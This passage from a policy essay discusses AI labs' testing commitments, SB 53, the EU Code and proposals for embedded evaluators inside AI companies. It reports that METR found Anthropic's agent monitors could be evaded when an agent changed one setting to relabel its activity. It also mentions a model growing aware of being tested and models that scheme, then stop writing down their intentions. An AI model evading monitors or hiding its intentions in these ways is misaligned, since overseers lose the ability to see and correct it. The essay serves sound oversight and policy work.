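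SaferAI grouped continuous monitoring with safeguards under "risk treatment", where the median score was 21%, slightly above the overall figure. The criteria follow Campos and colleagues, who call for a set testing frequency. SaferAI found that many companies instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. If a company promises to test "as appropriate", outsiders will struggle to show that a test was late.

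All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which makes it hard to judge whether an early warning threshold is low enough. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks they hadn't already identified, and frequent tests for hacking and biology won't reveal those risks.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more or less often than it promises. Some frameworks have also changed since the study. Anthropic scored 34% for a policy that still had a numerical rule for when to test, which the company dropped two months later. The scores are therefore better evidence of how little companies had committed to by late 2025 than of how often they test now.

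SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which could encourage them to word their commitments vaguely. Under such a law, the three-day delay that Anthropic disclosed in 2024 might have exposed it to a penalty, but a company that had set no deadline would not have broken its framework by taking just as long. SaferAI notes that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

One safeguard in the law against gradual weakening is that a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SaferAI had found that some commitments became weaker without clear justification. Publication doesn't prevent such changes, but it lets critics examine the reasons for them. A minimum testing frequency set in the law would be a stronger safeguard, because companies couldn't avoid it by writing a vaguer framework.

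### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model over the internet shortly before release. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work. Other industries have long used such arrangements. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank supervisors have a permanent presence at the largest American banks.

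METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI company in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity that the software labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could change a single setting to relabel its activity and avoid the monitors. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a fault that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

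The second assessment was METR's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, carried out with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The two organisations had planned to spend two days there but needed six, because early drafts of their report raised questions they could answer only on site. Someone already inside the company who knows its systems could start such an investigation much sooner.

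Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, argue that evaluators should have a permanent presence instead of making these short visits. Under their September 2026 proposal, evaluators would examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. They would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter and keep editorial control over it. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and it would have to respond publicly to the recommendations.

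Having evaluators permanently inside the company would help with the main weakness of flexible triggers: the company decides whether a change is "material". Outsiders who visit only after certain events depend on the company to tell them that an event has happened. Evaluators who attend meetings and read internal messages can notice a new training method or tool themselves and ask why nobody has reassessed the model. Staff also have less chance to prepare for them than for a scheduled visit.

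Embedded evaluators can also examine checkpoints during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model openly remarked on being tested rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of reinforcement learning. A model may also begin to scheme during training and later stop writing its intentions down. Someone who sees only the finished model would miss both changes. Checkpoint tests can run alongside training, so they needn't delay the release.

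Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, evaluators can raise an alarm but can't stop a training run. A named senior employee would be accountable for responding, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. The worst cases would also be reported to government, but mainly as a later step, since companies might refuse to host evaluators on those terms. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure to follow if the company ignores a finding. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but a company under more pressure might not. At OpenAI, an outsider who could go directly to the board might have changed the decision to let the evaluation continue after the security alert in June.

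Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an external review team desks, company laptops, continuing access and permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman later committed to employee-like access too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. For other companies, the public record still consists mostly of promises and the six days at OpenAI.

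Amodei also wants embedded evaluators to become a legal requirement. The November essay proposes five principles for American legislation:

- companies would have to assess risks;
- their models would undergo testing and auditing;
- companies would host embedded evaluators;
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI;
- government and industry would control the pace of AI development at the frontier.

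Speed limits and pacing would make assessment results much more important, because an evaluator's finding could affect how fast a company may train its next model as well as which safeguards it needs. The proposal partly serves Anthropic's interests, since the company already publishes risk reports and hosts evaluators, and a law would impose the same costs on its competitors. Lawmakers need not reject the proposal for that reason, but they should check its details against advice from people who don't work for a developer.

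### Secrecy and independence

Embedded evaluators may overhear research plans or learn techniques that a competitor would value. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site access can still be safer than remote access, because the company doesn't have to open sensitive systems to the internet. It can issue its own laptops, log what evaluators do and check any notes they take away. Contracts can also keep evaluators from joining a competitor for a time. American law already bars some senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave the job, from paid work at the banks they supervised. Under a similar rule, an evaluator might take fewer secrets to a competitor than an employee who is free to change jobs.

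Inviting outside evaluators also carries a legal risk that is hard to avoid. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's notes. A company that invites evaluators may therefore create evidence against itself that it would avoid by refusing them. This is a good argument for making embedded evaluation compulsory, so that more open companies aren't at a disadvantage.

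Confidentiality agreements can also weaken the reports. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report on the July incident, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR and Redwood Research explained how much the redactions mattered. Readers need at least that explanation, because a report without its main evidence can look more reassuring than the evaluators intended.

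Evaluators also depend on the companies, and METR has admitted that it fears discouraging future invitations. Daily contact could make this worse, since people find it harder to criticise colleagues they see every day. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff who don't work at the company should periodically review the findings. They would also rule out payments that depend on the result, and rotate evaluators where there are enough of them, though each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems.

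These measures do little if the company can choose a more lenient evaluator next time. An earlier Anthropic proposal, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would rate evaluators, assign them to companies, and forbid financial ties between the two. Assignment seems the strongest protection because an evaluator wouldn't lose the next contract by writing a harsh report, but it would need someone competent to do the assigning.

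### Too few qualified people

Few organisations can do this work, and evaluators who move into a company's offices have less time for other research and for tests before release. The number of people needed may still be manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five leading American laboratories. If, for illustration, each had one full-time evaluator for each of the three areas and one outside reviewer, the total would be twenty people, though that is probably too few for companies that run thousands of agents. It would be harder to find people who understand alignment research as well as the companies' own experts and would accept less money than a laboratory would pay them.

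A shortage of qualified evaluators can weaken a legal requirement for testing. The European Code requires tests by independent evaluators for most new models, but a company that searched early and found no qualified evaluators may go ahead without them, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar problem in a proposed American framework. CAISI, a federal testing body, would have to evaluate every leading model before release, but the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff.

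Regulators also need experts. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to recruit as actively as Britain's AISI. They also warned that nobody in the office was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI. Without experts, officials may be unable to judge whether the safety margin in each six-monthly report is large enough.

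### Can fixed intervals keep up?

A testing interval set by law can become too long before lawmakers notice. In the worked example, testing every six months, the Code's maximum interval, instead of every three lowers the warning threshold from 8.5 hours to about 5. If horizons doubled every two months, the threshold would fall to less than one hour. A company that routinely tested every six months and kept its old threshold would get its warning far too late.

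The Code reduces this problem by also requiring a new assessment after important changes, so six months is meant to be the longest gap. The drafting chairs also recommended revising the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 64-fold in two years. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers, but these recommendations don't cover the reporting intervals.

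Lawmakers could tie the maximum interval between reports to a published measure of progress, so that it shortens automatically when capabilities grow faster. But they would again have to choose a measure and keep companies from gaming it. A simpler approach is to keep a fixed maximum in law and let a regulator reduce it at short notice. Embedded evaluators could tell the regulator when this is necessary, since they would see a new training method or a sudden rise in test results before the next report was due.
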